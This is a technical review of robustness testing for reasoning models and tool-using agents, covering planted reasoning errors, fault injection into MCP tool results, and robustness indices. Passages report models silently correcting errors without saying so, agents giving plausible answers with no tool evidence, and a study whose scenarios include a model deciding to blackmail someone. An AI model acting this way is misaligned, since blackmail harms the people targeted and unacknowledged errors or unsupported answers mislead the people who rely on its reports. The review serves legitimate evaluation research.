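Ordinary training raised the clean score by 10 points but did not improve the score on problems with a flawed start. Training with both kinds of error gave the same clean score and 5 more points on problems with a flawed start. The untrained model had the highest retention, but only because its clean score was lower. The retention figures are also rough, because the clean and flawed sets may not contain the same problems.

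With 100 problems, these differences are too small to establish much. The 5-point gain has a standard error of about 6 points, and the apparent harm from ordinary training is a difference of one problem. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars for the flawed problems overlap. They call the gains on clean problems statistically significant, but by their own formula even the largest is about 1.5 standard errors. The idea deserves a larger test, preferably with kinds of error that the training didn't include.

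### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Reasoning models usually write their working in a thinking section, then give a final answer with a short solution. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the two parts separately. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of the thinking, ending at an arithmetic error, and the tested model continued from there.

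In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted thinking contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. Continuing from there, R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, calculated that Janet had ten eggs left to sell and made $20. In its final answer, the model correctly calculated that 3 + 4 = 7, leaving nine eggs and $18, but didn't mention the earlier error.

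The three R1 models reached a right answer after wrong thinking in 55 to 78% of cases on school mathematics problems, and did so in 41 to 59% of cases on harder ones. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases on the school problems. Qwen3-4B corrected itself in its thinking much more often, in 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of the harder ones.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, and they varied the test to rule out other explanations. The table shows how often wrong reasoning led to a correct answer on the school problems.

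| Model | Original test | "Wait" added after the error | Thinking stopped at the error | Question hidden | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 3.0% | 80.5% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 21.8% | 67.3% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 31.5% | 77.6% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 30.3% | 80.1% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

A lower figure here isn't necessarily worse. Phan and colleagues attribute the drop after "Wait" to models fixing the error openly in their thinking, since those cases aren't counted. Stopping the thinking at the error raises Qwen3-4B's figure, because the model must then correct the error in its answer. On the harder problems, "Wait" slightly raised the figures. Qwen3-4B's figure on those problems is uncertain, since the paper gives its original rate as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.

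The R1 models still recovered in 69 to 72% of cases after GPT-5 rewrote the school problems with new names and numbers, so memorization of the original problems does not explain the result.

The variants are less successful at showing that the models noticed the error. Hiding the question stops a model from rereading it, but the damaged thinking still includes the facts that Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four. The model can add the two numbers again while writing its solution, without comparing the result with the 6 it wrote earlier. An opening phrase that mentions the thinking doesn't force the model to use the conclusions in that thinking either.

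Changing the quantities as well as the result would be more informative. Suppose the thinking states that Janet eats five eggs and bakes with four, and correctly adds these to get nine, so there is no arithmetic error to repair. A model that uses the thinking should answer $14 when the question is hidden. If the question is visible, an answer of $18 would show that the model had gone back to it, and the tester could then check whether the model mentioned the conflict.

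### Did the model notice?

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then sorted the continuations into the three outcomes from the paper-box example: the error spreads, the model openly corrects it, or the model silently passes over it. The table shows how often the error spread to a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
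|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama are ordinary chat models, while DeepSeek's is a reasoning model. This difference probably explains much of the gap between these results and von Recum and colleagues' high recovery rates. Difficulty also matters, since Gemma rarely followed a wrong number in school mathematics but did so in 64.5% of cases on a set of long arithmetic expressions. The size of the error made little difference. The model could apparently solve easy problems without its written steps, so a high recovery rate on those problems may mostly measure how often it ignores the steps.

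Telling whether a model had ignored an error or corrected it proved much harder than counting wrong answers. Jia and Mu used a language model to make this judgement and tried four wordings of its instructions. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the wording. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other 97.4% of the time but matched the study's labels only 76% of the time, mostly because the study's labels counted too many continuations as open corrections. A reported self-correction rate therefore means little without the judge's instructions and a check by people.

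The count of wrong answers also needs checking. Two people reviewed a random sample of the hard reasoning tasks and found that the error had spread in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the study's labels. The scoring program had marked as wrong some correct answers that were words or option letters.

The wording of the continuation offers some evidence of whether the model noticed the error. A statement that 6 × 14 is 84, not 94, is a good sign. A bare "Wait" is weaker evidence, because one of the models von Recum and colleagues tested also wrote it after a correct step, before deciding that the step was fine. Testers should therefore count such phrases after correct insertions as well. They can also check whether the wrong value reappears later. Jia and Mu found that text unique to the inserted step appeared more often in continuations that went wrong, so the models had followed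 the step rather than failed by coincidence.

Researchers can test detection alone by asking a model to find the wrong step in finished reasoning, but the results don't predict recovery well. R1-Distill-Llama-8B found the error in only 10 to 14% of cases on three of five tasks in von Recum and colleagues' test, yet it had 95% accuracy on the logic puzzles after a wrong step. The two sets of tasks overlap only partly, but the gap suggests that a model can recover without being able to locate the error.

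Phan and colleagues averaged models' internal activity during answers that followed damaged thinking and subtracted the average for answers that followed clean thinking. Adding this difference to a model's activity while it worked made it better at finding errors in other texts, and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the damaged school problems from 77% to nearly 90%. Subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. This is the best evidence that some of the recovery involves detecting errors. It doesn't show how much, because a signal that can improve checking may not have caused every right answer.

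The same ambiguity exists when nobody has deliberately corrupted the reasoning. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied documents, 49.5% of the reasoning chains with at least one step unfaithful to the document still ended in the right answer. Some models had used facts from memory, and others had corrected themselves later.

### The model's own errors and other people's

Most of these tests insert errors written by GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-32B rather than by the tested model, which may respond differently to text it didn't write.

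*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the source of a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning changes its effect. In invented scenarios where a model might decide to blackmail someone, the researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage it, such as an expression of doubt. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's reasoning in another run. All three kinds had effects close to zero on the final decision. The researchers also had the model write many possible next sentences at the insertion point and chose one with the intended meaning. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects. In the text right after the insertion, the model ignored 11.4% of these sentences, compared with 24.5 to 27.6% of the others.

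The model ignored sentences from its own other runs as often as sentences from other sources, so fitting the context seems to matter more than who wrote the text. If the same is true of inserted errors, tests whose insertions fit the context poorly overstate models' robustness. Macar and colleagues studied decisions rather than calculations, so the size of the effect may differ in mathematics.

Where an error appears also affects whether models correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures how often models miss an error in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model that newer ones have since replaced. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding "Wait" cut the average across 14 open models by 89.3%.

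Von Recum and colleagues had some models continue damaged reasoning that other models had begun. The results suggest that the continuing model's ability matters more than which model began the reasoning. QwQ-32B got most of its answers right on 97 to 99% of problems, whichever model had started, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so on 65 to 68%. The damage came from outside the models in every case, so the experiment doesn't test how well they catch their own mistakes.

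Models find it much harder to recover from their own mistakes than from planted ones. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, collected 2,017 solutions containing errors that four open models had made themselves, on problems they solved in some attempts and failed in others. Only 231 of these solutions, or 11%, still reached the right answer. In Phan and colleagues' runs without planted errors, when the R1 models' own thinking was wrong on a school problem, the final answer was right in only about 7 to 11% of cases, compared with more than half when GPT-5 had planted the error. Part of the gap arises because models make their own mistakes where they are weak, while a planted error is often in a sum they can easily do.

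The four models in Theron's test also gave no useful warning of their errors. They stated their confidence after every step, and it still averaged at least 95% at the first wrong step. It fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. When Theron replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10%, the models corrected 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than when it was 95%. The same change after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. Prompting a model to doubt itself can therefore do as much harm as good unless something else identifies which steps to check.

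To test how a model handles its own errors, a tester can collect them by running the model several times on problems it sometimes gets wrong. A person or a stronger model finds the first wrong step, and the tested model continues from there. If there are too few natural errors, the next best choice is to plant errors by making small edits to the model's own text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to make separate edits for each model, changing only a few words or adding a negation while keeping the style and length. Testers should keep results from natural and planted errors separate, because a model that recovers from nearly all the planted ones may still miss most of its own.

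## Injecting faults into tool results

An agent's mistake can start outside the model, in the reply from a tool. In the invoice system, the model's tool call for a supplier's bank details might look like this, with the name of the tool and its arguments:

```
{"tool": "get_supplier", "arguments": {"supplier_id": "S-2081"}}
```

The software around the model sends the request to the supplier database and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. The model can't see the database any other way, so it can't tell from the reply alone whether the bank account is out of date.

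To test how an agent handles faulty tool results, a tester can put a proxy between the agent and the tool. The proxy forwards the agent's call to the real tool and receives the reply, which it can then pass on, change, delay or withhold. The tester doesn't have to modify the agent or the tool. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy of this kind called MCP-Injector. It works with agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

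### One call through the proxy

MCP-Injector handles each call in four stages:

1. **Observe.** It reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context of the call.
2. **Decide.** It chooses a fault at random from a weighted list, unless an earlier fault is still active.
3. **Act.** It forwards the call and alters the reply, or it produces an error or a delay itself.
4. **Record.** It writes what it did to a log, so the tester can later count the faults each run received.

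The random choices come from a seed, so the same seed and sequence of calls produce the same faults. The agent may still make different calls on a second run, so whole runs are not exactly repeatable.

The proxy can inject six faults. The last column gives each one's share of the weighted list.

| Fault | What the proxy does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | 71.2% |
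| Incorrect output | Replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Makes a small change to about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

The incorrect output is a crude silent error. A supplier record with a third of its words replaced at random would look odd to most readers, unlike one whose only error is last year's bank account number.

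Faults also differ in persistence, or how long they last. A permanent fault, such as an expired password, affects every later call until someone fixes the cause. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, affects one call and disappears. An intermittent fault, such as a server failing when it is busy, comes and goes. Persistence determines which repairs can work, because retrying helps with a dropped connection but not with an expired password.

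### A fault mix taken from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues based the shares on problems that people had reported. They collected up to 200 recent discussions of bug reports and proposed code changes from each of 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools, and had 57,240 discussions left after filtering. GPT-4o labelled the type and persistence of the fault in each discussion, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117. Agreement was 0.93 for type and 0.80 for persistence, where 1 is perfect.

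Most of the threads (42,411) described no failure. Another 13,824 described a failure with a clear type and persistence, and each combination of type and persistence is weighted by its share of those 13,824 threads. For example, permanent explicit errors appeared in 9,075 threads, so their weight is 9,075 / 13,824, or 65.6%.

These weights are relative frequencies among reports, not the rates at which tools fail. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of successful calls, which bug reports don't record. A single report might describe a tool that fails on every call or one that fails once in a million calls.

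Users are also more likely to report some faults than others. If a call times out but works on the second attempt, the user has little reason to report it, and nobody can report a wrong value they didn't notice. This probably helps explain why 91.3% of the weight is on permanent faults and 0.75% on transient ones. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call their mix a stress profile. It can show how agents respond to faults, but not how often an agent will fail in ordinary use.

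### What happened in 1,350 runs

The experiment used 25 tasks, two models and three agent frameworks, the programs that manage the exchange between a model and its tools. Each combination ran with three seeds under three conditions: without the proxy, with a proxy that changed nothing, and with faults. This gave 1,350 runs, 450 per condition. The second condition checked that the proxy itself did no harm, and it served as the clean run. GPT-4o-mini graded each finished answer out of 10, and unfinished runs scored zero.

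Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23, a retention of 0.40. The share of runs that finished fell much less, from 98% to 93%. Even among tasks that finished both with and without faults, the average score fell from 8.26 to 3.53. A tester who counted only crashes and timeouts would therefore have missed most of the drop in score.

The test was extremely harsh because each fault affected every tool, and permanent faults began with the first call. In most runs no tool ever worked properly, so many tasks had no answer the agent could reach. One agent explained that it couldn't use its map search and offered to try another approach, but the judge gave it zero on every measure. The score of 3.23 therefore mainly reflects what agents can do without working tools, and it includes low marks for some that admitted the problem.

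The results for individual tasks fit this reading. Scores fell by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory, but by 97% on a task that needed live data about video games. Adding more faults to a run did not lower the score further, presumably because the first had already ruined the run.

Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that the proxy injected were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about temporary faults, even though the proxy can imitate them.

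### Two model sizes and three frameworks

The two models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" for this pair. The estimated difference in retention was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. They say they can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, but an effect of 0.37 would be nearly as large as the overall retention of 0.40.

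With faults injected, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one finished 95.6%. About half of that gap was also present without faults, and the rest could be chance. When the larger model finished, its answers scored slightly higher than the smaller model's, at 3.68 against 3.26.

The larger model had no detectable advantage in this setup, but comparing two models from one family isn't enough to conclude that size doesn't help in general. Any other difference between the two could hide the effect of size. For instance, the larger model wrote longer outputs but had the same limit on how much text it could process. The tasks also did little to distinguish the models, which scored about the same even without faults. A general claim would require testing several sizes from several families, with faults that a more capable model could work around.

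Behavior differed more between frameworks than between models. The next table shows the share of runs with injected faults that finished, what the agents did right after a failed call, and how many calls they made.

| | MCP-Bench planner | LangChain | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, smaller model | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Finished, larger model | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| Tried another tool | 68% | 33% | 33% |
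| Tried the same tool again | 21% | 24% | 18% |
| Stopped and answered | 11% | 44% | 49% |
| Tool calls per run | 8.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The planner prompts the model for a new list of calls in every round, which encourages it to try something else. The other two frameworks stop as soon as the model writes a reply without a tool call. With faults injected, the planner lost 0.93 points more than LangChain did, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.86. The OpenAI framework lost 0.84 points more than LangChain, with an interval that includes zero. Iannillo and colleagues treat this as suggestive, partly because the planner made more calls and so encountered more faults.

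The planner also records the model's reasoning. In the records the researchers examined, the model never identified a fault as permanent. It tended to attribute the failure to the parameters it had passed and retry with a small variation, and in one run it called the same broken tool 12 times in a row.

Some agents gave plausible answers with no evidence from a tool. This happened in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and 21 of the 450 clean runs, so faults were not the main cause. In 17 of the 27, the agent never called a tool, so the faults could not have affected it. One of these agents converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. Answers without tool evidence earned 16% of all task-fulfilment credit in the runs with faults, compared with 5% in the clean runs. Testers should therefore record whether each answer rests on a tool result, because otherwise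 agents that ignore their tools will look the most robust.

### Temporary faults and rephrased requests

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested milder faults. The benchmark describes an agent's reliability with a function of three variables,

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda),$$

which is the chance that the agent completes a task in all $k$ repeated runs when the tester rewords the request at level $\varepsilon$ and makes the tools fail at level $\lambda$. A rewording level of 0.1 means synonyms, new date formats and a different order, and 0.2 adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. At a fault level of 0.2, about 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, through timeouts, refusals because of too many requests, partial or outdated replies, and changes of schema.

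The experiment covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per condition. A program checked the final state, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking, which avoids the problems of a judge model. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 96.9% of the time in the clean condition and 84.0% with both rewording and faults, a retention of 0.87 compared with 0.40 with MCP-Injector. The two experiments used different tasks and models, but the faults here are also less persistent, since an agent that hits a timeout can usually succeed on the next attempt.

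Gupta also counted how often agents recovered from explicit errors. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 (81%). Reflexion, a more elaborate agent that also reflects on its failures, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta concludes that simpler designs are more robust, but with so few faults, the 14-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors.

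The evidence comparing fault types is even weaker. Gupta reports that rate-limit errors did the most harm, with a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four successes (75 against 79). With mixed faults, the success rate was 96.25%, almost the same as in the clean condition, but Gupta reports elsewhere that the same fault level reduced the two agents' success rates by 7.5% and 10%.

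### How faults accumulate

An agent that makes many calls has many chances to meet a fault. If each call has a 20% chance of a fault and the faults are independent, the chance that all five calls in a task go well is $0.8^5$, or 33%. The chance of at least one fault is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5=0.67.$$

With ten calls, the chance of at least one failure would be 89%. To keep that chance below 10% over five calls, each call could fail at most about 2% of the time.

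The assumption that calls fail independently is wrong for permanent faults. If the tools are down throughout 20% of tasks and work perfectly in the rest, an average call still has a 20% chance of failing, but only 20% of tasks are affected. The per-call failure rate therefore doesn't determine how many tasks will have faults.

Retries also change the chance that at least one fault remains in a task. The table shows this chance for a five-call task, assuming the system retries a call only after an error message and each retry has the same 20% chance of a new temporary fault.

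| Fault | No retries | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, with an error message | 67% | 18% | 4% |
| Permanent, tools down in 20% of tasks | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Temporary wrong value, no error message | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Retries nearly eliminate temporary explicit errors. They do nothing about the wrong values, since nothing tells the system to try again.

### Noise from users and from tools

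*AgentNoiseBench* compares noise from users with noise from tools. User noise consists of ambiguous, contradictory or rambling requests, changes of topic and questions that probe the agent's limits. Tool noise consists of failed calls and incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded replies. Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to lower a reference agent's performance and ran each task four times. The next table averages the scores over all 25 model configurations.

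| Tasks | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with customers (τ²-bench) | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Everyday services (VitaBench) | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Searching for answers | 0.36 | not tested | 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy drop of 20.8%. This must be a relative loss, because the average absolute drop in their scores is about 11 points.

They also conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They suggest that a model can often use common sense to repair an unclear request but can't guess what a database contains. Their scores strongly support the conclusion for the customer conversations, where retention was 0.66 with tool noise and 0.89 with user noise, but in the everyday services the two kinds of noise did almost equal harm.

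Their scores also conflict with their conclusion that models which reason at length before acting were less robust in most scenarios. In four of the five comparisons between clean and noisy runs, these models kept a larger share of their clean score on average than the others. With tool noise in the customer conversations, for example, they kept 0.69 and the others kept 0.62.

Failed calls lowered the average score more than any other kind of tool noise, to 0.31. But in the e-commerce tests described earlier, plausible wrong values did more harm than open failures. The results may differ because the agents in those tests could fetch the value again, whereas an agent whose tool stays down never gets the information. Noise in the middle of a task usually did more harm than noise near the beginning or end.

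### A wrong argument that looks valid

A working tool can still return the wrong information if it receives the wrong request. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) altered the agent's first tool call before it ran, substituting another valid value for one argument, such as Manchester instead of London, a different patient's number or a date 180 days away. The tool replied correctly to the altered request, so the agent could notice the change only by comparing the reply with its original request.

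Gurram ran the same tasks with and without the change, giving 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This second increase is weaker evidence that the change caused the errors, because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the change. Agents rarely recovered by repeating the call with the correct argument.

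The high error rate on clean runs comes partly from the test software, which didn't give the models the names of their tools' parameters. When Gurram added the names, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was rarely a call to alter, and the increase of only 0.6 points in its error rate does not show that it was immune. The error rate was about 95% with or without the alterations. The model often wrote a tool call and a final answer together, and the test software accepted the answer without running the call. An earlier version of the study counted this as rejecting the bad input, but Gurram has withdrawn that analysis.

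The measured effect depended heavily on the scoring method. Gurram's main scorer recalculated the correct tool results and checked the agent's calls and answers against them. A panel of three judge models scored the same pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 points. The judges' reference texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", described the task but didn't give the answer, so the judges couldn't tell whether a temperature was right. A search for matching words even found a small improvement.

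### Retries, checks and recovery controllers

The simplest response to a failed call is to repeat it, but this can be dangerous when the tool does something irreversible. If a payment request times out, the payment may already have gone through, and a second request could pay the supplier twice. The usual protection is to give each payment a unique number so that the bank's system can detect the duplicate request. A tester can test this protection by letting the real call succeed in a test environment and withholding only the reply.

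A schema check catches an account number that arrives as a list, but accepts another supplier's account number because its format is correct. It would also accept all of Gurram's altered arguments. Catching these errors requires a cross-check, which compares the value with other data available to the system. The software can check that the supplier number in the call matches the invoice, and that the bank account in the reply matches the last payment. The second source has to be independent, because querying the same outdated database twice will return the same wrong account.

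A recovery controller chooses among such repairs. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) tests one that detects a problem, infers the likely cause, chooses a suitable repair and checks the result. It waits and retries after a timeout, rewrites a malformed argument, and repeats the document search if the results are outdated. A budget limits the number of attempts so the agent can't call a broken tool forever. The table shows the success rate on 100 simulated tasks.

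| Attempts allowed | Retry only | Start again with a new plan | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

The controller helped most when it had only one attempt. With five attempts, plain retries did nearly as well, because the simulation drew a new random fault for each attempt and most faults soon went away. Retries would do much worse against MCP-Injector's permanent faults.

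Suresh Babu and Agrawal also replaced some tool results with plausible wrong ones. With retrying alone, 14.6% of completed tasks ended in a silent error. The rate was 17.6% for the controller without its final check and zero with it. The perfect result probably depends on the simulation, where every task had a known answer and the wrong outputs followed a few templates. In a small test with a live model, the check raised success from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run in 30. With overt faults, the check didn't improve the success rate but raised the average number of calls per task from 2.3 to 3.3.

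A system can also reduce wrong answers by refusing to answer, so a repair can seem more effective than it is. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped the agent after repeated errors or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers and lowered the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. When Gurram rescored the runs with the stricter method, the agent had wrongly answered only 100 of the 186 affected tasks in the run without the monitor, fewer than the 130 expected if the tasks had been chosen at random.

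## Combining the scores into an error-tolerance index

An error-tolerance index combines a system's scores under many corruptions and severities into one number, so that testers can rank systems. The ranking depends on the formula. In one set of results from 2026, one system ranks first out of 18 under one formula and last under another.

The main formulas all start from the same kind of table. This example table lists made-up accuracies for a new invoice system and the older system it might replace. On clean invoices, the new system scores 80% and the old one 60%.

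| Damage | New: light | New: medium | New: heavy | Old: light | Old: medium | Old: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 78% | 74% | 66% | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| Blur | 76% | 64% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Missing fields | 82% | 76% | 70% | 58% | 54% | 50% |

### Errors relative to a baseline

Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average of error rates mostly reflects the hard ones. In ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a model's errors on each corruption by those of a fixed baseline model, AlexNet. The average of these ratios is the mean corruption error, or mCE:

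$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{base}}_{c,s}},\qquad \text{mCE}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c,$$

where $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $|C|$ is the number of corruptions. With typos, the new invoice system has error rates of 22, 26 and 34%, which add up to 82. The old system's add up to 150, so the ratio is 0.55. The ratios for blur and missing fields are 0.67 and 0.52, and the mCE is 0.58, which researchers usually write as 58.

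A low mCE can simply mean that a model is accurate. Sorting Hendrycks and Dietterich's seven classifiers by mCE gives the same order as sorting them by clean error, apart from two swaps between neighbours. Their relative mCE removes this advantage by subtracting each model's clean error first:

$$\text{relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_s\left(E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_s\left(E^{\text{base}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{base}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

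Typos raise the new system's error rate by 2, 6 and 14 points at the three severities, and the old system's by 4, 10 and 16, so the ratio is 22/30, or 0.73. The ratio is 1.00 for blur and 0.67 for missing fields, which makes the relative mCE 0.80. The new system makes far fewer errors than the old one, but blur adds just as many points to its error rate.

The brackets in the formula show that the clean error is subtracted once per severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without them, so a reader could subtract the clean error only once per corruption, which would change the 0.80 to 0.60. *DFM-X* (2023), a paper on training image classifiers, includes the brackets.

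Papers can also use the same name for different quantities. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, left out the baseline, so their "mCE" is an average error rate and their "relative mCE" is an average absolute drop. By their definitions, the new invoice system would have an mCE of 30.4% and a relative mCE of 10.4 points. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids the confusion by reporting both the plain average error and the mCE. It also notes that researchers had run ImageNet-C with slightly different software and names the paper that supplied its AlexNet figures. Anyone comparing mCE values from different papers should check that the baseline figures match.

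### The area under the curve

Another way to summarise the scores is to plot accuracy against severity and measure the area under the curve. Dividing by the length of the severity scale gives the average accuracy along it:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{s_{\max}}\int_0^{s_{\max}}A(s)\,ds,$$

where $A(s)$ is the accuracy at severity $s$. (AUC here has nothing to do with the ranking measure of the same name used for classifiers.) With only a few measured points, the tester joins them with straight lines. If the three blur levels are evenly spaced, the new invoice system's curve passes through 80, 76, 64 and 40%, and its average height is 66.7%. Dividing by the clean accuracy gives 0.83. Subtracting 1 from that ratio gives the area measure in Maurino's Error Sensitivity Profile.

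The result depends on where the tester places the levels. If the three levels are blurs of 1, 2 and 6 pixels, most of the scale lies between medium and heavy, and the same four accuracies give a lower ratio of 0.74. For the typo rates that Zhao and colleagues used (0, 10, 40 and 70%), even spacing would give the interval from 0 to 10% a third of the weight, while spacing by the actual rates gives it a seventh. The actual rates are the natural scale for typos. Levels that have only names, such as "subtle" and "obvious", have no true scale, so a plain average over them is less misleading than an area.

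To compare models that predict stock prices, Shankar, Thompson and Fiterau (2023, *Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration*) added noise to the test data and measured the area between each model's error curve and a baseline's. They then scaled the results to run from 0 to 1. On each of their three datasets, at least one model scores 0 and another scores 1, so they apparently stretched the scores to fill the range. If so, a score of 0 only means that a model was the worst of those tested, and adding an even worse model would raise nearly all the other scores.

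### Average and worst-case retention

Retention needs no baseline model, because it compares a system with its own clean score. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, define the average retention over $n$ combinations of corruption and severity as

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c,s}\min\left(\frac{A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}},\,1\right),$$

and the worst-case retention as

$$W=\frac{\min_{c,s}A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

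Because retention is capped at 1, a system gets no extra credit for doing better on damaged items than on clean ones. The new invoice system scored 82% with lightly damaged fields and 80% with clean ones, so its retention for light damage is recorded as 1. Its average retention is 0.87 and its worst-case retention, under heavy blur, is 0.50.

The gap between the average and worst-case figures shows how unevenly a system loses accuracy across conditions. A system with an average of 0.87 might lose about 13% of its accuracy under every kind of damage, or lose half under one kind and none under most others. Adding conditions to a test can lower the worst-case figure but never raise it, so worst-case figures are comparable only when the tests use the same conditions.

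### The Corruption Robustness Index

Since retention means little without the clean score, Cheng and colleagues combine both kinds with clean accuracy in the Corruption Robustness Index (CRI), the cube root of the product of the three numbers:

$$\text{CRI}=\sqrt[3]{A_{\text{clean}}\cdot R\cdot W},$$

with accuracy written as a fraction. For the new invoice system this is the cube root of 0.80 × 0.867 × 0.50, or 0.70.

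The OCR-Robust benchmark tests 18 systems on questions about images that contain text. The figures below are for its 330 questions about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. The last column shows a pipeline in which the OCR program PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts the text and GPT-5.1 answers from that text alone.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 with GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
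| Clean accuracy | 0.7152 | 0.7818 | 0.2636 |
| Average retention | 0.980 | 0.892 | 0.982 |
| Worst-case retention | 0.860 | 0.624 | 0.805 |
| Product | 0.603 | 0.435 | 0.208 |
| CRI | 0.845 | 0.758 | 0.593 |

Qwen is almost 7 points ahead of Gemini on clean images but well behind on the index, because its accuracy falls much further under the worst corruption. The pipeline would rank first of all 18 systems on average retention alone, at 0.98, but it has the lowest CRI. It answers only about a quarter of the questions correctly on clean images, and damaging the images barely lowers that.

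Cheng and colleagues present the CRI as a balance of clean ability, average retention and worst-case risk. But worst-case retention is the lowest accuracy divided by the clean accuracy, so the clean accuracy cancels:

$$\text{CRI}^3=A_{\text{clean}}\cdot R\cdot\frac{A_{\min}}{A_{\text{clean}}}=R\cdot A_{\min}.$$

The CRI therefore depends on two numbers, a system's average retention and its lowest accuracy in any of the 15 conditions. Average retention varies little among the 18 systems, from 0.84 to 0.98, while lowest accuracy ranges from 21% to 62%, so a system's CRI depends mostly on its result in one condition. Ranking the systems by lowest accuracy alone puts 14 of the 18 in the same place as the CRI does.

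The cancellation also means that a system can improve on clean inputs, get no worse on damaged ones, and still receive a lower CRI. Suppose a developer raises the new invoice system's clean accuracy from 80 to 90% and its scores on damaged invoices stay the same. Average retention falls from 0.87 to 0.77, the lowest accuracy is still 40%, and the CRI drops from 0.70 to 0.68. Plain retention has the same flaw, but a reader might expect an index that includes clean accuracy to be free of it.

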